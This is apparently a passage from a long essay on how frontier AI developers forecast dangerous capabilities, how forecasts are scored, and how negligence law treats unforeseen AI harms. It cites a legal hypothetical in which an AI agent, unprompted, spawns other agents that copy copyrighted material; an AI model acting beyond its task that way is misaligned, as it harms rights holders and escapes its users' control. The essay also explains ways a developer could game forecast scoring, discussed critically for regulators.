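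The revision loosened the rule, but unevenly. For known weapons, the protections stay on whatever the tests show, so the rule is as firm as before and unresolved results don't affect it. For automated research, an unresolved finding used to require a set of protections and now mainly requires an argument about risk. Judging whether that argument is good is harder for an investigator than checking whether a safeguard was on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that admitting limits is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. I agree with both points, and a weaker commitment, even an honest one, leaves regulators with more to do.

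Once OpenAI confirms that a model has reached the High threshold, its *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model confirmed to have reached Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI has often acted before confirming that a model had crossed a threshold, as it did with ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra. But it too has made allowances for competition. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the April 2025 revision let the company consider releasing higher-risk models, including when a rival had already released a similar one.

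OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The most useful change would be to turn its handling of Astra into a rule, so that whenever OpenAI cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the stricter controls apply automatically and a deadline starts for determining whether the model has it. Staff would then not have to win the argument for those controls each time a release is waiting.

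## What a wrong forecast shows about the forecaster

If a developer forecasts a 5% chance that a dangerous ability will appear and it does, critics will call the forecast wrong and the developer will answer that 5% isn't zero. Good and bad forecasters can both give that answer, so telling them apart takes some arithmetic and knowledge of what other competent people were predicting at the time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

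Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a long record, so no single forecast can show it.

Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose that ten of a hundred models cross some capability threshold. A forecaster who says "10%" about every model is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which models need protection. A second forecaster gives 80% to ten of the models, eight of which cross, and about 2% to the other ninety, two of which cross. This forecaster is also calibrated, and can tell which models are more likely to cross.

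The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, reflects both qualities. For N forecasts it is

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the example above, the first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second about 0.036.

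A 5% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.0025. When 5% is the right probability, these scores average an excellent 0.0475 in the long run. About one forecast in twenty will still score 0.9025, and a forecaster can avoid such scores entirely only by never calling anything unlikely.

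The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A developer that believes 30% but publishes 5% should expect a Brier score of 0.2725, compared with 0.21 if it had published what it believed. This incentive works only if developers care about their score, and a company may value an easier launch more than a 0.06 improvement.

### How much one miss proves

In a made-up example, 20 of 100 developers are careless. When a developer gives an event a 5% chance, it happens 5% of the time if the developer is careful and 30% of the time if the developer is careless. Each developer makes one such forecast, and the event happens for 4 of the 80 careful developers and 6 of the 20 careless ones. Six of the ten developers with a miss are careless, so one miss raises the chance that a developer is careless from 20% to 60%.

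In this example, one miss raises the chance that a developer is careless from 20% to 60%, but a regulator that punished all ten developers who missed would be punishing four careful ones. A success lowers the chance only from 20% to about 16%, because 14 of the 90 developers whose event didn't happen are careless. It takes about six successes to cancel one miss.

Nobody knows what share of real developers is careless, and that share heavily affects how likely it is that a developer who missed an ability was careless. If only 5% of developers were careless, a miss would raise the chance that a given developer was careless from 5% to 24%. In real cases, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two miss rates, here 30% for careless developers and 5% for careful ones. If no reasonable test would have revealed an ability, careful and careless developers will miss it equally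 often, so the miss is not evidence of carelessness.

### A run of misses

A longer record helps. In a second invented example, a developer makes 20 independent forecasts at 5%, and four of the events happen. A calibrated forecaster would expect one. The chance of four or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3,

which comes to about 1.6%. The careless developer of the first example, whose "5%" events happen 30% of the time, would see four or more about 89% of the time.

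The 1.6% is the chance that a careful developer would have a record this bad, not the chance that this developer was careful. A regulator watching sixty careful developers would expect about one of them to have such a record through luck. Under the first example's assumptions, four misses and sixteen successes make it 71% likely that the developer is careless. That is not much higher than after a single miss alone, because the sixteen successes are evidence that the developer is careful.

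Real forecasts are also rarely independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's testers have brought out far less of the model's capability than outsiders will. If they have, each of the twenty events has a 30% chance of happening, and if they haven't, each has about a 2.2% chance. Each event still has a 5% chance overall, so the developer is right to say 5% every time. But the chance of four or more misses is about 9% instead of 1.6%, because one mistake can cause them all.

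The AI writer Todd (2026) scored his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and several of his forecasts were too low for that one reason.

An investigator should group a developer's wrong forecasts by cause before counting them. Four wrong forecasts that follow from one bad assumption are closer to one mistake than to four. A developer that knew all its forecasts rested on that assumption should still have to explain how carefully it checked the assumption.

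### What outsiders predicted about benchmarks

Frontier developers release too few models for anyone to collect long records of their forecasts on most dangerous abilities. A quicker test is to compare a developer's forecast with what competent outsiders predicted at the same time. If the outsiders were just as surprised, the miss tells us little about this developer in particular. Their forecasts are also free of hindsight bias if they wrote them down beforehand.

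The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised one of the first good records of AI forecasts. In 2021 his group paid professional forecasters, through the platform Hypermind, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On the exam MMLU, the forecasters predicted 57% and the best model got 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

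The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter, and the MATH result came out on the forecasts' target date. Had it come a day later, the error would have looked much smaller. But Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no limit on the width of its distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3% even by 2026.

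A larger record comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests) and specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, four of the first 38 questions settled concerned AI progress. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%.

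A developer that gave these outcomes a 10% probability would have matched the superforecasters and done worse than the specialists. The specialists seem the fairer comparison for a company of AI researchers, though the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was also much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. A developer can therefore do worse than the median and still forecast as well as most competent people, so investigators should look at the whole range of outside forecasts.

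The results for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
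| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The hacking forecast was the worst of the five. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would bring them more scrutiny.

The same people also forecast OpenAI's own threshold findings. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three related forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but a developer that was surprised by its biology rating in 2025 shared that surprise with many others.

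### Two opposite errors in biology

An example from biology shows why it matters which ability a forecast was about. For its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025.

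The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed that test. By their own reasoning, the experts should have put the risk about five times higher than they did. They also thought that safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a related scenario, where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus.

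Forecasts of what people could do in a laboratory with AI were wrong in the other direction. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models from mid-2025 as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists did worst, predicting 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

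Experts expected AI to take years longer to pass the virology test than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. If Anthropic or OpenAI also overestimated how much its model could help a novice when it made its precautionary rating in the summer of 2025, it made the same error as most of the specialists, so the error is poor evidence of carelessness.

### The forecasts for 2026

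Most of the surprises in 2026 again came from AI progressing faster than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions from its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May, panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

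The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September. He also cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. On 20 November 2026, about 28 years before that date, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

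Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger's August review of ten forecasts made in January, found that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted overall. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but logistics was roughly on track, and AI was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests by itself.

### When everyone was surprised

A surprise that everyone shared is weaker evidence of carelessness, because it suggests that ordinary competence wasn't enough to foresee the event. This excuse gets weaker each time forecasters repeat the error. Anyone could have missed the MATH result in June 2022, but after that the error was public knowledge, and a competent forecaster should have corrected for it.

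Steinhardt showed that better forecasts were possible. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had publicly warned that Hypermind's median for MMLU, 72.5%, looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to respond, and the result still fell far outside their distribution. Bad luck could explain their first miss, but it is harder to blame for the second.

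Two good forecasts don't prove much, so Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. An investigator could use a developer's files to check its reasoning in the same way, and would often learn more from that than from how accurate the forecasts were.

By 2026, no frontier developer could claim that it didn't know about the pattern. A company would be careless to forecast its next model's hacking skill with the same unadjusted method that underestimated its last three models, even if every rival did the same. But raising every estimate would have made forecasts of the laboratory trial even worse, so the sensible course is to correct each kind of forecast by its own record, and to widen the range where there is no record.

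Agreement among outside forecasters can also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, found that repeated measurements of AI progress depend heavily on a small number of sources. If fifty forecasters extrapolate the same METR chart, their forecasts are in effect one opinion.

Frontier developers have inside information, so they should forecast better than outsiders, and Todd's scoring suggests that they can. He found that the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while nearly everyone else had expected progress to be slower than it was.

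### Errors that all lean one way

Careless work produces errors in both directions. If a developer's errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of it underestimating all ten of ten dangerous abilities would be about one in a thousand. Such a consistent pattern suggests a flawed method or wishful thinking.

A developer's forecasting errors should be compared with those of outsiders, which have also tended in one direction. Respondents to Epoch's survey had no obvious reason to play down the industry, yet they predicted combined revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, when the true figure was $30.4 billion. Someone who underestimates hacking scores, biology ratings and revenue is probably just slow to believe in fast progress. A company that underestimates only the dangers, while its forecasts of commercially useful skills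 are accurate or too high, has made the errors that benefit it. That pattern would justify a search of the company's internal messages, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since people can sincerely believe what suits them.

Forecasters who are learning tend to stop erring consistently in one direction. American businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had predicted, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the predicted rate, according to *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a study of Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026.

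### How a developer could game the score

A developer that knew a regulator would judge it by its Brier score could improve that score by adding easy forecasts. If it made one terrible forecast, scoring 0.9025, and 99 correct forecasts that absurd things had no chance of happening, its average would be 0.009. Something similar happened by accident in the 2022 tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

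Subtracting the outsiders' Brier score from the developer's on each question keeps the developer from improving its record by adding absurd questions, since everyone scores zero on those. If outsiders gave an ability a 40% chance of appearing, the developer gave it 5%, and it appeared, the developer did worse by 0.9025 − 0.36, or about 0.54. If the outsiders had also said 5%, the difference would be zero. The developer has to file its forecast before seeing the outsiders' forecasts, or it could copy them.

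A forecaster can also improve their score by exploiting the rules for resolving a question. LEAP asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems including the Riemann hypothesis. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave it 2%. He explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, which takes at least two years from publication. He noted with satisfaction that this rule would help his Brier score.

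It probably will, even though AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mayland did nothing wrong, and his 40% forecast for 2030 was more optimistic than the panel's median of about 20%. But a developer could use the same trick to publish a reassuringly low probability for a danger it fully expected. Regulators should score the forecast as written and also ask what the developer believed about the underlying ability.

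The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities given to an event that then happens. If a catastrophe happens, a developer that had given it one chance in 100 scores 0.9801, and one that had given it one chance in 10,000 scores 0.9998. The second developer gets almost no extra penalty for a probability a hundred times lower. The logarithmic score, −ln(p) for an event that happens, is better for forecasts of disasters because it separates the two more clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 9.2.

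Companies can also affect whether anyone can score a forecast. Epoch's respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion would rise to high in 2025. OpenAI removed the category from its framework that April, so nobody could score the forecast. There is no sign that it did so to undermine the survey, but a regulator should require companies to keep measuring anything they have made forecasts about.

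All of this needs outside forecasts on every question the developer answers. Until recently those were slow and expensive to get, but AI may have changed that. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. That is well above where Abaluck had placed them. By November, AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He adds that researchers still need to learn how well they do on less conventional ones.

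On the day a developer files its forecast, a regulator could ask several of these systems each of the developer's questions, with much the same precautions that Abaluck proposes for his evaluators.

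## How negligence law judges harm that nobody predicted

A poor forecasting record may concern a regulator, but it isn't enough to win a negligence lawsuit. Most frontier developers are American companies. Under American law, a person who sues one of them for negligence must show that each of three things is more likely true than not: the developer owed them a duty of care, it breached that duty, and the breach caused an injury of a kind that courts compensate. According to the law professor Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, these requirements are meant to identify "undue carelessness".

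### Where a wrong forecast enters the case

Developers will rarely win by arguing that they owed no duty, because courts now define duty very broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. One exception is that people generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it had no way of knowing about the plan and no obligation to alert anyone. A written forecast can weaken this defence, because a developer that has predicted that its next model may help criminals break into hospitals can hardly claim later that it had no reason to consider that risk.

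Most of the argument will be about breach. The developer may have forecast carelessly, for instance by testing only a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions, or it may have forecast well but done too little about the danger it predicted.

Some careless developers escape liability because the victim has to show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness. Suppose a developer skipped a test that had a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. That may have been careless, but the victim can't show that the test would probably have prevented the injury, and under the usual rule gets no compensation. Some states make an exception for patients whose doctors' carelessness reduced their chance of recovery, and victims of AI may ask courts to extend it. Other victims will never get as far as suing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan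 and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Finally, a negligence claim requires an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, as Choi notes, but has not committed negligence in the legal sense. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers would therefore give nobody a claim unless someone could trace an injury to their absence. Regulators have to deal with bad work that injures nobody, because negligence law can't. Courts also often reject claims for lost profits alone, so a forecasting error that shut down thousands of businesses for a day might go largely uncompensated.

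### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether its owner had been careless depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if

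B < P × L

Since few precautions remove a danger completely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to delay a release for more safety work. The delay would cost $40 million, which should include users' losses from waiting as well as the company's lost revenue. The harm the delay might prevent would cost $5 billion.

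| Cut in the chance of harm | Harm prevented on average | Is a $40 million delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | $10 million | No |
| 0.8 percentage points | $40 million | It breaks even |
| 1.5 percentage points | $75 million | Yes |

Skipping the delay is careless if the delay would cut the chance of harm by 1.5 percentage points, but it looks reasonable if the developer estimated a cut of 0.2 points. The outcome of the lawsuit then depends on whether that estimate was reasonable.

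A court would only have to decide whether a competent forecaster would have put the cut above 0.8 points, not what the true figure was. A developer that weighted the two estimates equally would have an average of 0.85 points, worth $42.5 million, and should have delayed. So it isn't enough for the developer to show that the low estimate was possible, or even as likely as the high one.

The same arithmetic applies to deciding whether to check the estimate. Suppose a $1 million test had a one-in-ten chance of showing the developer that the cut was really 1.5 points. That finding would lead to a delay with a net benefit of $35 million, so the test would be worth $3.5 million on average, more than its cost. A developer that settled on 0.2 points without running the test was careless, even though its arithmetic about the delay was correct.

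In real cases, judges usually tell juries to decide what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them a formula, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. In experiments that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish a car maker more harshly if it had weighed the cost of a safety feature against the lives it would save. A careful developer may therefore worry about writing down its reasoning, even though that reasoning is its best evidence of care.

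### The kind of harm and its exact course

Courts don't expect anyone to foresee exactly how an accident will happen. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) illustrates this with a 1949 case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*. A company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat with gasoline-soaked fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion is what one would expect from gasoline near a flame, even though nobody could have predicted that a rat would cause it.

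A developer that knows its model can hack is in a similar position if the model breaks into a company through a previously unknown flaw, which corresponds to the rat. A developer that prepared for hacking has a better defence if its model instead helps someone invent a new toxin, because that is a different kind of harm.

Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. The description could be as broad as "harm from a powerful AI model", which would cover everything, or as narrow as "an attack through this particular flaw", which would cover almost nothing. Two judgments about one fire in Sydney Harbour show how far the outcome can vary. A ship called the *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil, which caught fire and burned a wharf and other ships. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal, held that the ship's operator was not liable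 to the wharf's owner, because on the evidence in that case nobody could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1966 it held the same operator liable to the owners of the burned ships, who had persuaded it that a competent engineer would have seen a small risk of fire. A small risk was enough because stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

Negligence law therefore treats errors about the kind of ability a model will have differently from errors about when the ability will arrive or how strong it will be. A developer that foresaw serious hacking ability in 2027 can't escape liability for an attack in 2026 just by showing that the ability came early. Showing that the damage was greater than anyone expected usually doesn't help either, because a careless defendant generally pays for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of injury. The developer's estimates of date and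 strength are still relevant to whether it breached its duty of care, because they affect how much care seemed worthwhile at the time.

If a criminal misuses a model and the crime was unforeseeable, courts tend to treat it as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own statements about misuse, to weaken this defence. They also caution that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and that some courts have protected gun makers from liability for misuse the makers could plainly foresee. Courts in different states could easily reach different answers about the same AI model.

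### Custom, professional judgment and inside knowledge

A developer in court will often say that it tested its model the way everyone else does. Courts give this weight as evidence, but it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry one. Hand, who decided this case too, held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind available technology. Radios were cheap, and other tugs that heard the forecast had taken shelter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force, because courts judge companies by reasonable practice and not only by common practice.

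The ruling matters more for AI than for most industries because so few companies set the custom. If three frontier developers all skip an inexpensive test for a dangerous ability, they have all followed industry practice but may still be negligent. Choi thinks, however, that courts would expect a developer to know commonly used techniques but not cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. The method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025 for forecasting rare behaviours probably lies between the two. A developer would have had a good excuse for not using it in the month it appeared, but that excuse weakens each year the method remains inexpensive, public and useful.

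Courts defer more to custom when they judge professionals. The classic English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had given him no muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether the drug was worth its risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if others would do something different. The jury found for the hospital. In 1997 the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must be able to withstand logical analysis.

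Choi suggests that a customary standard of this kind may suit AI, since practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about what is reasonable. Developers would still face some scrutiny, because experts would have to testify about the custom and courts could punish obviously unacceptable practices. The standard would protect a developer that missed a capability after relying on trials with human novices instead of benchmarks, as long as a responsible body of evaluators thought this choice sensible. That body might consist of rival companies with the same reasons to test too little. Courts could reduce this risk by counting independent evaluators, such as METR and the AI Security Institute, as part of the profession.

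A developer's knowledge can raise the standard of care it must meet. The American Law Institute's summary of tort law, which judges often follow, treats above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances a court should consider. A developer that has seen rising hacking scores in partly trained versions of its model must act on them, even if every outsider would have been surprised. Ignorance doesn't similarly lower the standard. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Rane also describes, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it. It caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. The court rejected his argument that he was not intelligent enough to have seen the danger. A court can likewise hold a developer to what a reasonable developer would have found out, so avoiding tests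 whose results it might not like gives it no legal advantage.

### When surprises are normal

Frontier developers openly admit that their models surprise them. Legal scholars disagree about whether this makes a harmful surprise more foreseeable or less.

Rane argues that a model's unpredictability makes the harm more foreseeable. If developers know that their models sometimes behave erratically, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, and the particular form it takes doesn't matter. By this reasoning, a developer should deploy such a model only with reasonable precautions, and perhaps not at all.

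Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry more that courts will let users and developers escape liability. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. Without being told to, the agent creates several other agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and both the user and the developer can say that they neither intended nor foresaw the copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use the system's observable features, including its safety design, as evidence of how careful the people behind it were.

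Choi thinks the developer's excuse is weak. Even if the model's behaviour was too unpredictable for anyone to foresee the specific harm, he would probably still hold the developer responsible for "sending out a volatile system without proper controls".

Rane's argument goes too far if it makes every surprise foreseeable. "Something unexpected might happen" is true of every new model, so a developer would be strictly liable for whatever followed, however careful it had been. A Georgia court rejected a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a chatbot it knew would make things up. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court replied that a publisher is not negligent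 merely because it knows it can make a mistake, as such a rule would impose strict liability.

A developer who knows that a system is unpredictable should consider precautions that protect against many harms at once, including ones nobody has thought of. Examples are isolating the model during tests, monitoring what it does, releasing it to a few users first and keeping the ability to withdraw it. In the Hand formula, P for such a precaution is how much it reduces the combined chance of all these harms, so P can be large even when each harm is very unlikely. A developer may therefore be careless for having nothing in place to limit the damage from an unpredicted ability, even if it was not to blame for failing to predict that ability.

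A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The law still allows other evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

### Choi's case for examining the builders

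Choi argues more broadly that debates about AI liability concentrate too much on the technology. The EU's AI Act bases duties partly on how much computing power went into a model, and product liability depends on a defect in the product. Both draw attention away from the people who designed, tested and maintained the system, which Choi believes lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Under negligence law, they would have to explain what they did. In his essay, published in September 2024, Choi observed that courts didn't need to wait for legislation. Three days later, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have written a duty of reasonable care for AI developers into law.

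Choi describes two possibilities. If AI developers count as ordinary employees, their companies share liability for carelessness at work and will buy insurance against it. A company might then try to avoid liability by giving jobs such as data cleaning to independent contractors. If AI developers count as professionals, like doctors, they would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for AI work when Choi wrote, and they might also need licences.

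The approach suits failed forecasts particularly well because someone chose the tests, decided when to stop and signed the threshold finding, and a court can question those people about their reasons. But Choi acknowledges a serious weakness. Courts need an agreed idea of good work, and decades of effort to define reasonable software development have failed to produce one. He found early AI standards vague, including the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which leaves the choice of thresholds to human judgment. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI because a small community builds the most capable models using similar methods.

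A company may also blame a junior tester for a decision its executives made. If managers allowed three days for a test that needed three weeks, the tester may have done as well as anyone could. Investigators should therefore ask who controlled the deadline and the budget, as well as who ran the test.

### What courts have decided so far

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether a frontier developer was negligent for failing to foresee what its model could do. *Walters* remains one of the few rulings on a frontier developer's negligence of any kind, and it offers limited guidance. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) explains that OpenAI won on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown damages.

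In ruling on fault, the court relied on OpenAI's repeated warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025), notes that OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in those efforts. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, leading the industry would not be enough if the whole industry lagged. But Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, so the court had no higher standard to apply. Future plaintiffs will need that evidence. They may also find it easier to counter the argument about warnings if they never used the product. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack, for example, would have had no chance to read ChatGPT's warnings.

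Many more cases are pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits in which users and families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order set out how the courts would manage the cases and did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit, a ruling that was also procedural, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

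These cases are more about how ChatGPT tends to treat vulnerable people than about an ability that nobody foresaw. The negligence claims will probably depend on causation and each case's facts, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts. The cases could still establish useful rules about how much testing a developer owes the public before release.

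The two Californian lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack are closer to the subject, but neither rests on negligence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued in September under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Lotz reports its allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which is a claim that they foresaw the danger. The state sued in November under the same law and also alleged public nuisance. Bonta, the attorney general, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A judge may have to decide how predictable the attack was, but could rule on both suits without deciding what negligence law requires of forecasters.

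### Judging a forecast after the disaster

Jurors in a negligence case must judge a developer on what it could have known at the time, but they know what happened next. For half a century, psychologists have been measuring how much such knowledge affects people's judgment.

Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. In one of them, students read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Fischhoff told another group that the British had won, and they said the passage alone made this 57% likely. Students who heard that the Gurkhas had won also gave that outcome a higher probability. In a later experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as though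 they didn't know the ending, but they still couldn't ignore it.

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related error called outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when one knows exactly what risks the decision-maker faced. In one of their cases, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the decision more highly when the man lived than when he died. Hindsight bias can't easily explain the difference, because the students also knew the risk was 8%. Most of those asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings.

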